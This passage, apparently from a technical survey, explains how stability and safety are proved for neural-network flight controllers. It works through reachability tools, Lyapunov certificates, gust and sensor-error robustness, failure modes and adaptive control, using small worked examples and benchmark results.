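Another approach is to restrict the network before training so that every possible training result keeps the loop stable. In the one-state example, suppose a fixed controller supplies −0.6x and a network adds π(x), with π(0) = 0. If the actuator is within its limits, then x⁺ = 0.5x + π(x). If the network is also built so that |π(x)| never exceeds 0.4|x|, the deviation shrinks by at least 10% per step whatever the network learns, so designers can concentrate on performance during training.

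*Robust Optimal Safe and Stability Guaranteeing Reinforcement Learning Control for Quadcopter* (Gu and Kumar, 2024) uses this design. A linear controller and a network both send commands to the quadcopter, and the method limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in its input. Solving a matrix inequality built from quadratic constraints first gives the largest permissible constant, the linear controller and a region of guaranteed stability. Reinforcement learning then trains the network within that limit to follow a reference path with little control effort. An earlier version of the method overestimated the constants of large networks, so Gu and Kumar use a semidefinite program for tighter estimates.

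Their guarantee requires the plant's uncertain parameters to stay within known bounds, and engineers must bound how strongly the nonlinear part of the motion responds to each state and command. The equilibrium must also stay the same when the parameters vary. A heavier payload can violate this last condition because the old hover thrust no longer balances the weight.

Designers can build guarantees into a recurrent equilibrium network, which is a type of network with memory. Its neurons may feed one another in a loop, so its equations must first have exactly one solution. The equation h = ReLU(2h − 1) has two, 0 and 1, so it doesn't define an output. Detailleur and colleagues give a matrix condition that guarantees exactly one solution. For a single neuron of the form h = ReLU(ah + b), the condition reduces to a < 1. Revay, Wang and Manchester, who introduced these networks, also showed how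 to guarantee that the network itself is stable, meaning that its memory of old inputs fades.

But a stable network does not guarantee a stable aircraft. A guarantee for the loop needs a condition that links the network and the aircraft, and dissipativity is a general way to state one. A system is dissipative if its stored energy, or some similar quantity, never rises by more than its inputs and outputs supply. If the bounds for the network and the aircraft together allow no net supply, the total stored in the loop cannot grow, and under slightly stricter bounds it must decay to zero.

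The choice of bound determines which controllers the network can implement. For example, the plant x⁺ = 0.9x + u is stable without control. With the controller u = −kx, each step multiplies x by 0.9 − k, so the loop is stable for any k between −0.1 and 1.9. A constraint on only the size of the command has to account for commands in the wrong direction, so it permits only |k| < 0.1. That excludes the best gain, k = 0.9, which removes the deviation in one step. A dissipativity constraint that accounts for the command's direction permits the whole stable range.

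That range is valid only for the plant the designer assumed. If the plant's factor is actually 0.8, a controller with k = 1.85 meets the constraint but multiplies x by −1.05 at each step, and the loop diverges. On the unstable plant, x⁺ = 1.1x + u, k must be above 0.1, so a bound on size alone cannot guarantee stability without a separate stabilizing controller. Even with that controller, no network structure can make the loop recover from beyond the actuator's limit at |x| = 10.

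## Computing every state the aircraft can reach in a fixed time

Engineers who cannot find a Lyapunov function often prove a weaker claim, that an aircraft starting in any of a given set of states will not enter an unsafe state within T seconds. They compute reachable sets, each of which contains every state the closed loop can be in at a given time. If none of the sets up to time T includes an unsafe state, the claim is true. The method works on a finished controller. It also suits a climb or a turn, where the aircraft isn't meant to stay near one equilibrium.

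But the claim covers only the time up to T, so it can hold for a loop that diverges later. In the one-state example, x⁺ = 1.1x − clip(0.6x, −1, 1), one could correctly prove that x stays below 11 for 20 steps from a start at 10.1, even though x would keep growing and the aircraft would be lost.

### One step, and how its error grows

The exact reachable set of a nonlinear loop usually has too complicated a shape to compute, so tools compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. For each control period, a tool does the following:

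1. It takes a set that contains every possible current state.
2. It encloses every command the network could give for those states, for instance by bound propagation.
3. It pushes the states and commands through the aircraft's equations for one control period.
4. It encloses the result in a set of some simple shape, which becomes the starting point for the next period.

If the computed sets contain no unsafe states, the aircraft is safe for the time analyzed. If they include an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may never enter that part of the set.

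Suppose x starts between 1 and 1.5. Then 1.1x is between 1.1 and 1.65, and the controller's correction is between 0.6 and 0.9. Treating the two as independent gives a next state between 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and 1.65 − 0.6 = 1.05. The true range is 0.5 to 0.75, since each state simply halves. The interval calculation adds the two spreads, which multiplies the width by 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, while in the real loop they partly cancel and leave 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5. Repeating the step makes this much worse:

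| Step | True set | Computed interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 1.5] | [1, 1.5] |
| 1 | [0.5, 0.75] | [0.2, 1.05] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.375] | [−0.41, 1.04] |
| 4 | [0.06, 0.09] | [−2.01, 2.17] |
| 10 | [0.0010, 0.0015] | [−11.3, 11.6] |

After ten steps the aircraft is almost exactly at its equilibrium, but the computed interval extends past 10, a region from which no controller can recover. Splitting the starting interval helps little because each piece also grows by a factor of 1.7 per step. Halving the width of the pieces adds only about 1.3 steps before they grow to the same size.

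With two or more state variables, the shape of the enclosure adds another error, called wrapping. If a square set of states turns by 45° at each step without changing size, a box with upright sides has to be √2 times as wide to contain it. The next step starts from that larger box, so the error compounds. After eight steps the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

### Remembering where each value came from

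A zonotope avoids much of this growth. It describes a set as a center plus multiples of shared symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. With e as one such symbol, the starting interval is x = 1.25 + 0.25e. Then 1.1x is 1.375 + 0.275e and the correction is 0.75 + 0.15e. Both contain the same e, so subtracting the correction from 1.1x gives 0.625 + 0.125e, which is exactly [0.5, 0.75]. Rotating a zonotope also adds no wrapping error.

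Some error returns when a neuron switches within the set. If x starts between 1 and 2, the controller reaches its limit partway through that range, so no single line describes the correction. The tool approximates the correction with a line and adds a new symbol for the leftover error. This gives a next state between 0.37 and 1.2, compared with a true range of 0.5 to 1.2 and an interval result of 0.1 to 1.6. New symbols accumulate from step to step, so tools must eventually merge some of them and lose precision.

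Taylor models handle nonlinear equations of motion by expressing the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. For example, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 to within 0.0003 when θ is between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. The polynomial preserves the relationships between variables, and only the small remainder is treated as an ordinary interval.

Joint encodings put several steps of the network and the aircraft into one problem, so every quantity remains tied to the starting state. Mixed-integer programming can solve that problem exactly, but it is slow.

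### The airplane and quadrotor benchmarks

The ARCH-COMP workshop runs a yearly comparison of tools for closed loops with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Two of these concern flying vehicles with 12 state variables:

| Tool | Airplane | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | claim false, 6.8 s | proved, 33 s |
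| CROWN-Reach | claim false, 6.1 s | proved, 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | claim false, 1.9 s | unknown |
| immrax | no result listed | no result listed |

The airplane must keep its sideways displacement within 1 unit and its three attitude angles within 1 radian for two seconds. Each velocity component and angle starts anywhere between 0 and 1. JuliaReach started from the highest value of each and found a violation within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. At that starting point, the airplane is drifting sideways at about 1.3 units per second, so the controller has less than a second to stop it. Such a finding is as rigorous as a proof because the tools compute a reachable set around the failing trajectory to rule out numerical error.

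The benchmark only loosely resembles a real airplane. Its controller commands three forces and three moments directly, so the model has no wing that could stall. Its mass, moments of inertia and gravity are all set to 1.

The quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. Its positions and velocities start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, but its tilt and rotation rates start at exactly zero, so the proof doesn't cover recovery from an upset. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the set a hundredfold in each of six dimensions, to a trillionth of its original volume.

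The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons, and Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025. Frequent control steps make the problem harder because each one adds error. On a cart-pole benchmark with a control step every 0.02 seconds, CORA succeeded only after the starting set was cut to 40% of its width in each dimension. Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify, as it does for Lyapunov proofs. CORA took 412 seconds on a navigation controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds on one trained to resist perturbed inputs.

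### Branch and bound over the whole flight

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) introduced CLIPPER, a method that applies the branch-and-bound approach of network verifiers to the closed loop. CLIPPER lays out all the time steps as one graph, in which the state at each step feeds into the next copy of the controller and the equations of motion. It encloses each nonlinear term of those equations between two flat surfaces, so the same linear bounds can pass through both the equations and the network.

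By default, CLIPPER computes a box at each step and discards the relationships between the variables. If a box is too large to settle the question, the program recomputes that step with bounds expressed in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. If that fails too, it can split a neuron, the starting set or the state at an intermediate time. In a test with a fixed number of splits on two benchmarks, allowing intermediate splits made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

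These are the times in seconds on some of the benchmarks, where a dash means that the tool reached no result:

| Benchmark | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
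| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |
| Airplane (sets only) | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |

The airplane claim is false, so its row gives the time to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true claims in the full suite. It is slower than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because turning vehicles rotate the set of states and CLIPPER's boxes are prone to wrapping. An older mixed-integer tool, OvertPoly, took about 50 times as long as CLIPPER on the unicycle.

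CLIPPER never split a neuron on these benchmarks. In the initial pass on the unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons could switch within the computed sets. Most of the error came from the equations of motion. For small flight controllers, better enclosures of the aerodynamics may therefore help more than faster network verification.

Akinwande and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, though they checked the settings for rival tools against those tools' own competition scripts. Their times can't be compared with the competition's, because they replaced the differential equations with discrete steps. This also changed which claims could be proved. CORA and CROWN-Reach had proved the quadrotor claim in continuous time, but no tool proved the discrete version. Three other claims that tools had proved in continuous time were false in discrete time, perhaps in some cases because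 the discrete model skips a goal that the continuous trajectory passes through. A reachability result therefore applies only to the model and the treatment of time used to prove it.

### A drone shaped like a gliding seed

*Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) tests these tools on a drone with more realistic aerodynamics. The drone is a few centimeters across, imitates the winged seed of the Javan cucumber, and steers by shifting its center of mass. The two-dimensional model has six state variables, and its lift and drag follow one formula at small angles of attack and blend into another at large ones.

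The controller is tiny, with hidden layers of six, four and one neurons, and it updates its command every half second. The researchers trained it to imitate a conventional controller that steers the drone down a straight 45° glide path. Ideally, they would have proved that from any starting state, the drone eventually comes within a fixed distance of the path and stays there forever. They could not express this claim in any of their tools. CORA does not handle unlimited time, and Marabou, a network verifier, does not handle differential equations.

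They therefore divided the problem and checked the network alone, using Marabou and a specification language called Vehicle. One property required the network to command nose-down whenever the drone was more than a given distance above the path. With ordinary training, the network satisfied this only for distances of 46 or more, and the best of several special training methods reduced that to 27. The matching nose-up property needed a distance of 42 for every network. The horizontal positions in the model's range span only about 41 units, and the researchers concede that such wide margins are useless in practice. A third property, that the command stays moderate near the path, failed at every distance they tried.

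Kessler and colleagues used CORA to check the closed loop over 20 seconds of flight. The drone started at one fixed speed and pitch angle, with only its height varying, between 1.43 and 4.29. CORA proved that the drone ends within 2 units of the path when controlled by a network trained against worst-case input errors. For the ordinary network, the computed set of reachable states did not fit within that distance. This suggests that the training helped, but Kessler and colleagues note that the ordinary network may have learned to imitate the original controller less well.

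CORA needs the first and second derivatives of the equations, and for the full model these had more terms than MATLAB could handle. The researchers simplified the formula for the angle of attack by leaving out the effect of the drone's rotation, so the proof covers only the simplified model. The computed sets still grew exponentially. The researchers limited this growth by splitting the range of starting heights and using time steps of 0.01 seconds, but some runs then took more than eight hours. When they let a second state variable vary at the start, the sets grew out of control again. The model also leaves out turbulence, although the drone is meant to drift on the wind.

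### From a fixed time to unlimited time

A finite calculation can prove a claim about all future time if the reachable set ends up inside the starting set, X. Suppose every trajectory that starts in X passes only through safe states and is back in X after T seconds, even if it leaves X in between. The same argument then applies to every later interval of T seconds, so the aircraft stays safe forever. This requires that the controller and equations don't change over time and that T is a whole number of control periods.

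In the one-state example, the interval [−1, 1] maps to [−0.5, 0.5], which lies inside it, so one step is enough. But treating state and control as independent gives [−1.7, 1.7], and the proof fails. The proof also fails if the starting set is [1, 1.5], which never returns inside itself because its states move toward zero and stay there.

The flight results above don't have this property. The quadrotor climbs away from its starting set, so its proof covers only five seconds. A new run could start around the target altitude, but its starting set would need some width in tilt and rotation rate, because the quadrotor would be unlikely to return with both at exactly zero. The glider never returns to its old position, so engineers would have to measure its distance from the path instead. They would also have to let all the variables that affect this distance vary at once, which is what made CORA's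 sets explode.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to prove safety for unlimited time without computing reachable sets. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving claims about programs that interact with differential equations. The paper's method, VerSAILLE, starts with an envelope, a rule that gives the permitted commands in each state. An engineer uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to help prove that any controller obeying the rule is safe forever. The proof relies on a forward invariant set. In the paper's example of one car following another, this set excludes states where even emergency braking would come too late.

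Software then turns the envelope into a formula relating the network's inputs to its outputs, and a network verifier checks whether the formula holds for every state in the invariant. If it does, the safety proof carries over to the network. Such formulas usually contain products of variables, so Teuber and colleagues also built a procedure for checking them with verifiers designed for linear formulas.

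For the one-state example, the invariant could be |x| ≤ 9, and the envelope could permit any command u within the actuator's limits that keeps |1.1x + u| ≤ 9. At x = 9, this permits only commands between −1 and −0.9. The two-neuron network always outputs a permitted command. The verifier checks a single evaluation of the network, so no error can build up over time.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to cruise control, steering and airborne collision avoidance. The collision avoidance case shows why the envelope proof is needed. Researchers had earlier verified properties of such networks in isolation, but others later found trajectories on which the networks allowed near mid-air collisions. For flight control, the hard part would be finding an invariant and proving the envelope safe for realistic aerodynamics. Kessler and colleagues judged even their glider's equations too complex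 for KeYmaera X.

### Bounded, but not necessarily convergent

Both routes prove that the aircraft stays within a set forever, but not that it settles. In the one-state example, the controller u = −0.1x satisfies the envelope at every state, but the loop becomes x⁺ = x, so a deviation of 8 remains 8 forever. Convergence isn't guaranteed even when the loop maps a set strictly inside itself. The high-gain loop x⁺ = 0.9x − clip(2x, −1, 1) maps [−0.6, 0.6] into [−0.55, 0.55] but keeps oscillating.

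Proving convergence requires a quantity that keeps shrinking, which a Lyapunov function provides. A reachability proof can extend the result by showing that the aircraft gets from a large starting set into a small region where engineers have already proved convergence. In the one-state example, V(x) = x² is easy to verify for |x| ≤ 5/3, where the controller is linear, and every state with |x| ≤ 9 enters that range within 23 steps. Together these facts prove convergence from all of [−9, 9]. The quadrotor benchmark's goal restricts only altitude, but a proof of this kind would also have to show that the tilt, velocities and rotation rates reach the convergent region.

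## Bringing gusts, sensor errors, failures and damage into the proof

Most of the proofs so far assume still air, exact sensors and an undamaged aircraft. Dropping any of these assumptions makes the proof slower to check and usually shrinks the region it covers or weakens its conclusion.

### Gusts and input-to-state stability

Let w be the gust during one step, so that the closed loop becomes x⁺ = f(x, w). Since the state cannot settle at zero in a lasting gust, control theorists replace asymptotic stability with input-to-state stability, which requires

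‖x_k‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(W)

after every number of steps k, where W is the size of the largest gust. The term β depends on the starting state and shrinks to zero as k grows. The term γ depends only on the gusts and is zero when there are none. So the effect of the starting state fades, and any deviation that remains comes from the gusts.

In the one-state example, |x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + |w| as long as the controller is within its limits. Repeating this gives

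|x_k| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2W.

Gusts of up to 0.3 therefore leave a deviation of up to 0.6, which is the deviation a steady gust of 0.3 produces, because 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.6. Gusts of this size also shrink the recoverable set from |x| < 10 to |x| < 7, by the earlier formula 10(1 − D). For an unstable plant with limited actuators, input-to-state stability can hold only locally, with bounds on the starting state and the gusts.

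Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition that a network verifier can check:

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), with ψ(w) ≤ ν and ν/κ ≤ ρ.

Here ψ(w) limits how much a gust can raise V in one step. The inequality must hold for every allowed gust and every state in the box with V(x) ≤ ρ, and the next state must also lie in the box. The aircraft then never leaves the set V(x) ≤ ρ, because at its edge V loses at least κρ per step and gains at most ν, which is no larger than κρ. The theorem also guarantees convergence if there are no gusts.

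Applying the inequality repeatedly gives a stronger result:

V(x_k) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏV(x₀) + ν/κ.

So V eventually falls to about ν/κ or below. In the example, V(x) = |x|, ψ(w) = |w| and ν = 0.3. For a region |x| ≤ ρ with ρ > 5/3, the largest valid κ is 1/ρ − 0.1. The requirement ν/κ ≤ ρ then simplifies to ρ ≤ 7, which is the true limit.

Its estimate of the final deviation is much worse, because a single κ has to suit the slowest state in the region. With ρ = 6, κ is 1/15, and the proof shows only that |x| falls to about 4.5. Engineers can lower this bound by repeating the check on a region just larger than the last bound. Three more checks bring it to about 2.5, then 1.0, then 0.6.

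The verifier must now cover every combination of state and gust. If each variable's range is split into four pieces, adding three wind components to six state variables raises the number of boxes from 4,096 to 262,144.

A limit on the size of each gust also excludes strong but brief gusts. Li and colleagues note that a similar theorem handles disturbances with a limited total. In the example, while |x| is below 10, it cannot rise by more than |w| in a step. Gusts whose sizes add up to 5 therefore cannot push |x| from 4 to above 9, even if a single gust is stronger than the controller.

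### Robust Lyapunov functions

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, avoid the extra variables. They assume that the disturbance d is simply added to the equations of motion:

ẋ = f(x, π(x)) + Gd, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x).

The matrix G determines which state variables the disturbance affects. The worst disturbance pushes the state in the direction that raises V fastest, which adds ‖∇V(x)G‖ε(x) to the rate of change of V. The verifier can therefore check a condition on x alone:

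∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V(x)G‖ε(x) ≤ −ω(x) wherever ‖x‖ ≥ μ.

Here ω is a small positive function that sets the required rate of decrease. The condition excludes a ball of radius μ around the equilibrium, where the disturbance can exceed the controller's correction. If the ball is small compared with the verified region, the result is uniform ultimate boundedness, which means trajectories enter a small set around the equilibrium within a limited time and stay there. That set must contain the ball, so it is usually somewhat larger than the ball.

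Wei and colleagues trained a controller and a V for each of six simulated systems. The table shows four of them, with the time needed to check that V decreases:

| System | States | Disturbance | μ | Share of the box in the proven set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque of up to 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 0.3 | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction under the cart | 0.05 | 5.4% | 13 s |
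| Planar quadrotor | 6 | sideways wind acceleration of up to 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | – | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force of up to 0.025 N | 0.24 | – | 9.5 h |

On the pendulum, a standard linear controller covered only 23% of the box. The quadrotor also settled faster, in 1.95 seconds on average compared with 4.81 under a linear controller, and used about 13% more control effort. However, the proof covers only very weak wind. The craft has a mass of 2 kg, so the modeled wind pushes it with at most 0.006 newtons, roughly the weight of 0.6 grams. Tilting by 0.02° would cancel that force. The quadrotor result shows that the method works with six state variables, but it doesn't establish that the craft can handle a noticeable gust.

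The verifier can also report success when its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the quadrotor, the required rate of decrease just outside the ball is only about 10⁻⁷, so a run that ended this way would not strictly prove that V falls there.

### Sensor errors

Suppose the sensor in the one-state example always reads 1 too high. Near zero, the command is then −0.6(x + 1), and

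x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.6(x + 1) = 0.5x − 0.6.

This loop converges to −1.2 instead of zero. At −1.2 the sensor reads −0.2, and the controller's small correction is just enough to hold the aircraft there. If the error varies between −1 and 1, |x| eventually falls to about 1.2 or less, so the worst case is the same.

Unlike the gust, this bias doesn't shrink the region of attraction. When x is close to 10, the controller applies its maximum output whether the reading is 9 or 11. The bias would have to reach about 8.3 to shrink the region, and by then the equilibrium would have moved to −10.

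Sensor errors matter more when the controller responds more steeply to its inputs. Wei and colleagues assume exact measurements, and they allow their quadrotor's controller to change its command by up to 24 newtons per unit change in the state. A measurement error of 0.01 could therefore change the thrust by up to 0.24 newtons, 40 times the wind force their proof covers.

### Proofs that include an observer

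Often the sensors don't measure the whole state, so an observer estimates the rest. The observer runs a copy of the aircraft model and corrects it with each new reading. Because the observer has its own state, a proof for this arrangement, called output feedback, must cover the aircraft and the estimate together.

Suppose the one-state example has an observer that corrects its estimate x̂ by 0.8 times the difference between the reading and the estimate. Let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. While the command is within its limits, the equations are

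x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.6e, e⁺ = 0.3e.

The function V = |x| no longer works because it can increase. If x = 0 and e = 1, the controller reacts to a deviation that doesn't exist and pushes the aircraft away from equilibrium, which raises V from 0 to 0.6. The function V = |x| + |e| works because its next value is at most 0.5|x| + 0.9|e|, so it falls by at least 10% per step even if the aircraft temporarily moves away from equilibrium. This proves convergence from every start with |x| + |e| ≤ 5/3.

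Sensor noise n adds at most 0.8|n| to V at each step. The gust condition then applies with κ = 0.1. If |n| ≤ 0.2, then ν = 0.16 and ν/κ = 1.6, so the aircraft and its estimate stay in the same set.

An observer that estimates the whole state doubles the number of variables in the proof, as it did for Yang and colleagues' lidar quadrotor. Covering lidar noise too would add an error variable for each of the six rays, raising the total in that proof from 8 to 14.

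### Camera errors on a taxiing aircraft

When the sensor is a camera, nobody has equations that give the exact image for every position of the aircraft. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) leaves the images out of the proof and assumes only that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within known bounds.

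Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the states from which errors within given bounds could cause a failure within a fixed time. It places a grid over the state space and works backward from the final time. At each grid point, it finds the errors that bring the system closest to failure and records the remaining margin. If the margin is positive, no sequence of errors within the bounds can cause a failure in that time. The calculation becomes exact only as the grid spacing approaches zero.

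Lin and colleagues applied this to a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft must stay within 10 meters of the centerline for 20 seconds. They verified this for an aircraft that starts on the centerline, using error bounds that contained 99.68% of the network's errors on simulated test images. Each calculation took at most two seconds.

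The remaining 0.32% of errors matter because the camera takes many images. If it takes ten per second and each has an independent 0.32% chance of an error outside the bounds, the chance of at least one such error in 20 seconds is about 47%. One such error might do no harm, but the proof no longer applies once it occurs. Lin and colleagues also found that the original steering gains failed at 99.7% coverage, while other gains were still safe.

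Their other test was a rover whose neural network controller steers around obstacles. With its headlights off, the rover's position error can grow by 0.1 meters per second in each direction. The researchers used α,β-CROWN to bound the commands the network might give for the possible position estimates, then used a grid to calculate which starting states were safe for five seconds. Bounding the commands took about 30 minutes, and the grid calculation took about 20 seconds.

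They also simulated 10,000 random error sequences from each grid state, using the controller that the network had learned to imitate. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states, probably because random errors rarely keep pushing in the same harmful direction. In a separate test with one obstacle, the region that the set-based tool NNV 2.0 classified as unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's.

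The grid makes the method practical for only a few variables. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three states plus time require 100 million points, and six states plus time would require 100 trillion. Like other reachability results, the taxiing proof covers only a fixed period and doesn't show that the aircraft settles on the centerline.

### Each failure is a different plant

Unlike a gust, a failure changes the aircraft's equations. For example, losing an engine on one side reduces the thrust, and the remaining thrust turns the nose. The aircraft may then need a different speed and a constant rudder deflection to fly straight. A proof centered on the old equilibrium no longer applies.

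Suppose two control surfaces share the work in the one-state example. Each supplies half of the network's command, up to 0.5. If one surface jams at a position that contributes j, the loop becomes

x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.5 clip(0.6x, −1, 1) + j.

| Condition | Where the aircraft settles | Starting states that recover |
|---|---|---|
| both surfaces work | 0 | −10 to 10 |
| one jams at its center, j = 0 | 0 | −5 to 5 |
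| one jams at j = 0.2 | 1 | −7 to 3 |
| one jams at j = 0.4 | nowhere | none |

In the last case, the network loses control of the aircraft because it keeps steering back to x = 0, where the working surface would have to hold a constant deflection. A different control law could aim for x = −4, where the aircraft's natural growth exactly cancels the push of the jammed surface, leaving the working surface free to correct deviations. This does not establish whether the aircraft could fly safely at x = −4.

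A single proof can sometimes cover a continuous range of failures. Wei and colleagues point out that if the equations of motion are linear in an uncertain parameter, the rate of change of V is also linear in it. The worst case then lies at one end of the parameter's range, so the verifier only has to check the two ends. With several parameters, it has to check every corner of their range, 1,024 of them for ten parameters. In the example, V = |x| decreases with both full and half control power whenever 0 < |x| < 5, so it also decreases with any amount in between.

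### Switching between modes

Even with a proof for every failure mode, the aircraft's state may be outside the verified region when a failure happens. At x = 6, the example aircraft recovers if both surfaces work, but not if one jams at its center. Engineers must therefore also prove that normal flight keeps the state inside the region verified for the failed aircraft.

Repeated switching adds another danger. A loose connector might fail and recover many times, or software might keep changing its diagnosis and loading different control laws. Consider two closed loops with the states x₁ and x₂:

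- Loop A moves (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0).
- Loop B moves (x₁, x₂) to (0, 2x₁).

Each loop on its own brings the state to zero in two steps. But if the loops alternate, a state that starts at (0, 1) moves to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), so the deviation doubles at every step.

The separate Lyapunov proofs are both correct. Under loop A, V_A = |x₁| + 3|x₂| falls by at least a third per step, and under loop B, V_B = 3|x₁| + |x₂| does the same. In the first step, loop A reduces V_A from 3 to 2, but V_B is 6 at the new state. After a switch to loop B, the next step reduces V_B from 6 to 4, but V_A is then 12 when the system switches back to loop A, compared with 3 at the start.

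A common Lyapunov function V, one that decreases in every mode, rules this out, because V keeps falling no matter when or in what order the switches come. In the two-surface example, V = |x| is a common function for normal flight and for a surface jammed at its center, as long as |x| < 5. Loops A and B cannot have a common function, because alternating between them makes the state diverge. Even when a common function exists, the region it proves stable may be much smaller than the regions proved for each mode separately.

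Another solution is to require a minimum time between switches. Suppose V falls to at most a fraction r of its value at each step within a mode, and a switch multiplies it by at most M. If every mode lasts at least τ steps and M·r^τ < 1, V falls overall despite the jumps. For loops A and B, r is 2/3 and M is 3, so this condition guarantees that three steps are enough, though two also suffice because each loop has reached zero by then. Designers can build such a delay into software that selects the control law, but they cannot enforce it on switches caused by a loose connector.

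### Combinations and unlisted failures

The number of cases grows quickly when failures can occur together. An aircraft with ten control surfaces, each of which can fail in four ways, has 40 single failures and 720 pairs. If any number of surfaces can fail at once, there are nearly 9.8 million combinations.

Shi and colleagues' planar quadrotor took 49 seconds to verify. At that rate, checking every single failure and pair of failures would take about 10 hours on one machine, while checking all the combinations would take 15 years. Many combinations also couldn't be proved stable, because they would leave too little control to fly the aircraft. Engineers therefore have to decide which combinations are too unlikely to include.

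More computing can't extend a proof to failures that nobody listed. If a maintenance error reverses both control surfaces in the example, the loop becomes x⁺ = 1.7x near zero, and every small deviation grows by 70% per step. The proofs for jammed surfaces are still correct, but they don't apply to this plant. The aircraft would need some way to detect in flight that it no longer matches any listed case.

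### Networks that keep learning in flight

Wing damage can change an aircraft's behavior in too many ways to list. An adaptive controller handles this by adjusting itself in flight. NASA tested this approach on a modified F-15 with its Intelligent Flight Control System, in which a neural network learned to compensate for differences between the aircraft's actual and expected motion.

Learning in flight makes the proof much harder because an adaptive controller's weights change with time instead of staying constant, so they become part of the state. A network with a thousand weights can add a thousand state variables, far too many for verifiers that divide the state space into boxes.

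In the early 2000s, NASA-funded researchers used a Lyapunov function to prove that a neural network's learning settles from any starting point if the data come from a fixed set. The proof does not show that the aircraft returns to trim. In flight, the data change as the aircraft moves, partly because of the network's own commands. For changing data, the researchers proposed a monitor that would detect instability as it developed. They tested the idea on data from an F-15 simulator and described the results as heuristic evidence.

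Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, included the aircraft. The work, done at the research institute SRI International in 2010, used a controller model from NASA in which the state consists of the roll, pitch and yaw rates. For each of these rates, let z be the tracking error, the difference between the desired and actual rate, and let y be its integral over time. Let r be the part of the damage's effect that the network fails to cancel. The equations are

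ż = −K_p z − K_i y + r, ẏ = z,

where K_p and K_i are fixed gains. Tiwari's method, bounded verification, fixes the form of the Lyapunov function in advance, here V = z² + by². A program for solving polynomial inequalities, QEPCAD, then searches for a value of b that works in every state.

The choice b = K_i makes the terms that contain y cancel, which leaves

V̇ = −2K_p z² + 2zr.

V therefore falls whenever |z| is greater than |r|/K_p. Tiwari reports the solution b = 10, which doesn't match the gains in the paper. Those gains require b = K_i, which is 12.25 for roll, 6.25 for pitch and 4 for yaw. The conclusion still holds with these values, and anyone can check this by hand because the method produces an explicit certificate.

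Tiwari proved that if r² never exceeds 1, then z² always returns to 1 or below, whatever the damage, the network's starting weights or the functions it uses. But the assumption about r already requires the network to have learned the effect of the damage to within that bound. The model also leaves out actuator limits, which would make some damage impossible to recover from even if the network had learned its effect perfectly.

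The conclusion is also weaker than convergence, so it allows motion that a pilot would not call stable. If r keeps oscillating between −1 and 1 at the wrong frequency, the yaw-rate error swings between about −0.35 and 0.35 every three seconds forever. If the units are radians per second, that is about 20° per second in each direction.

Tiwari also shows, without assuming anything about the size of r, that z² repeatedly falls to 5% of r² or less, at least in the limit. But the yaw oscillation satisfies this too, because z and r pass through zero together twice each cycle.

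Tiwari did prove convergence for the aircraft and the network's weights together, under stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that the damage has a constant effect and that the functions the network combines to produce its output have constant values. Tiwari considers the first assumption reasonable and the second strong. These functions normally depend on the aircraft's motion, so their values change whenever the aircraft maneuvers.

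An adaptive controller can also fail to learn because the flight data contain too little information. Some designs use recursive least squares to estimate a new model of the damaged aircraft from these data. Tiwari showed that the estimate may never improve if the measurements don't vary in the right directions. Random variation of 0.1% helped in one numerical example, but the estimate was still off by 10% after 10,000 updates. The NASA model came close to this worst case, and multiplying the data by a large factor improved its convergence.

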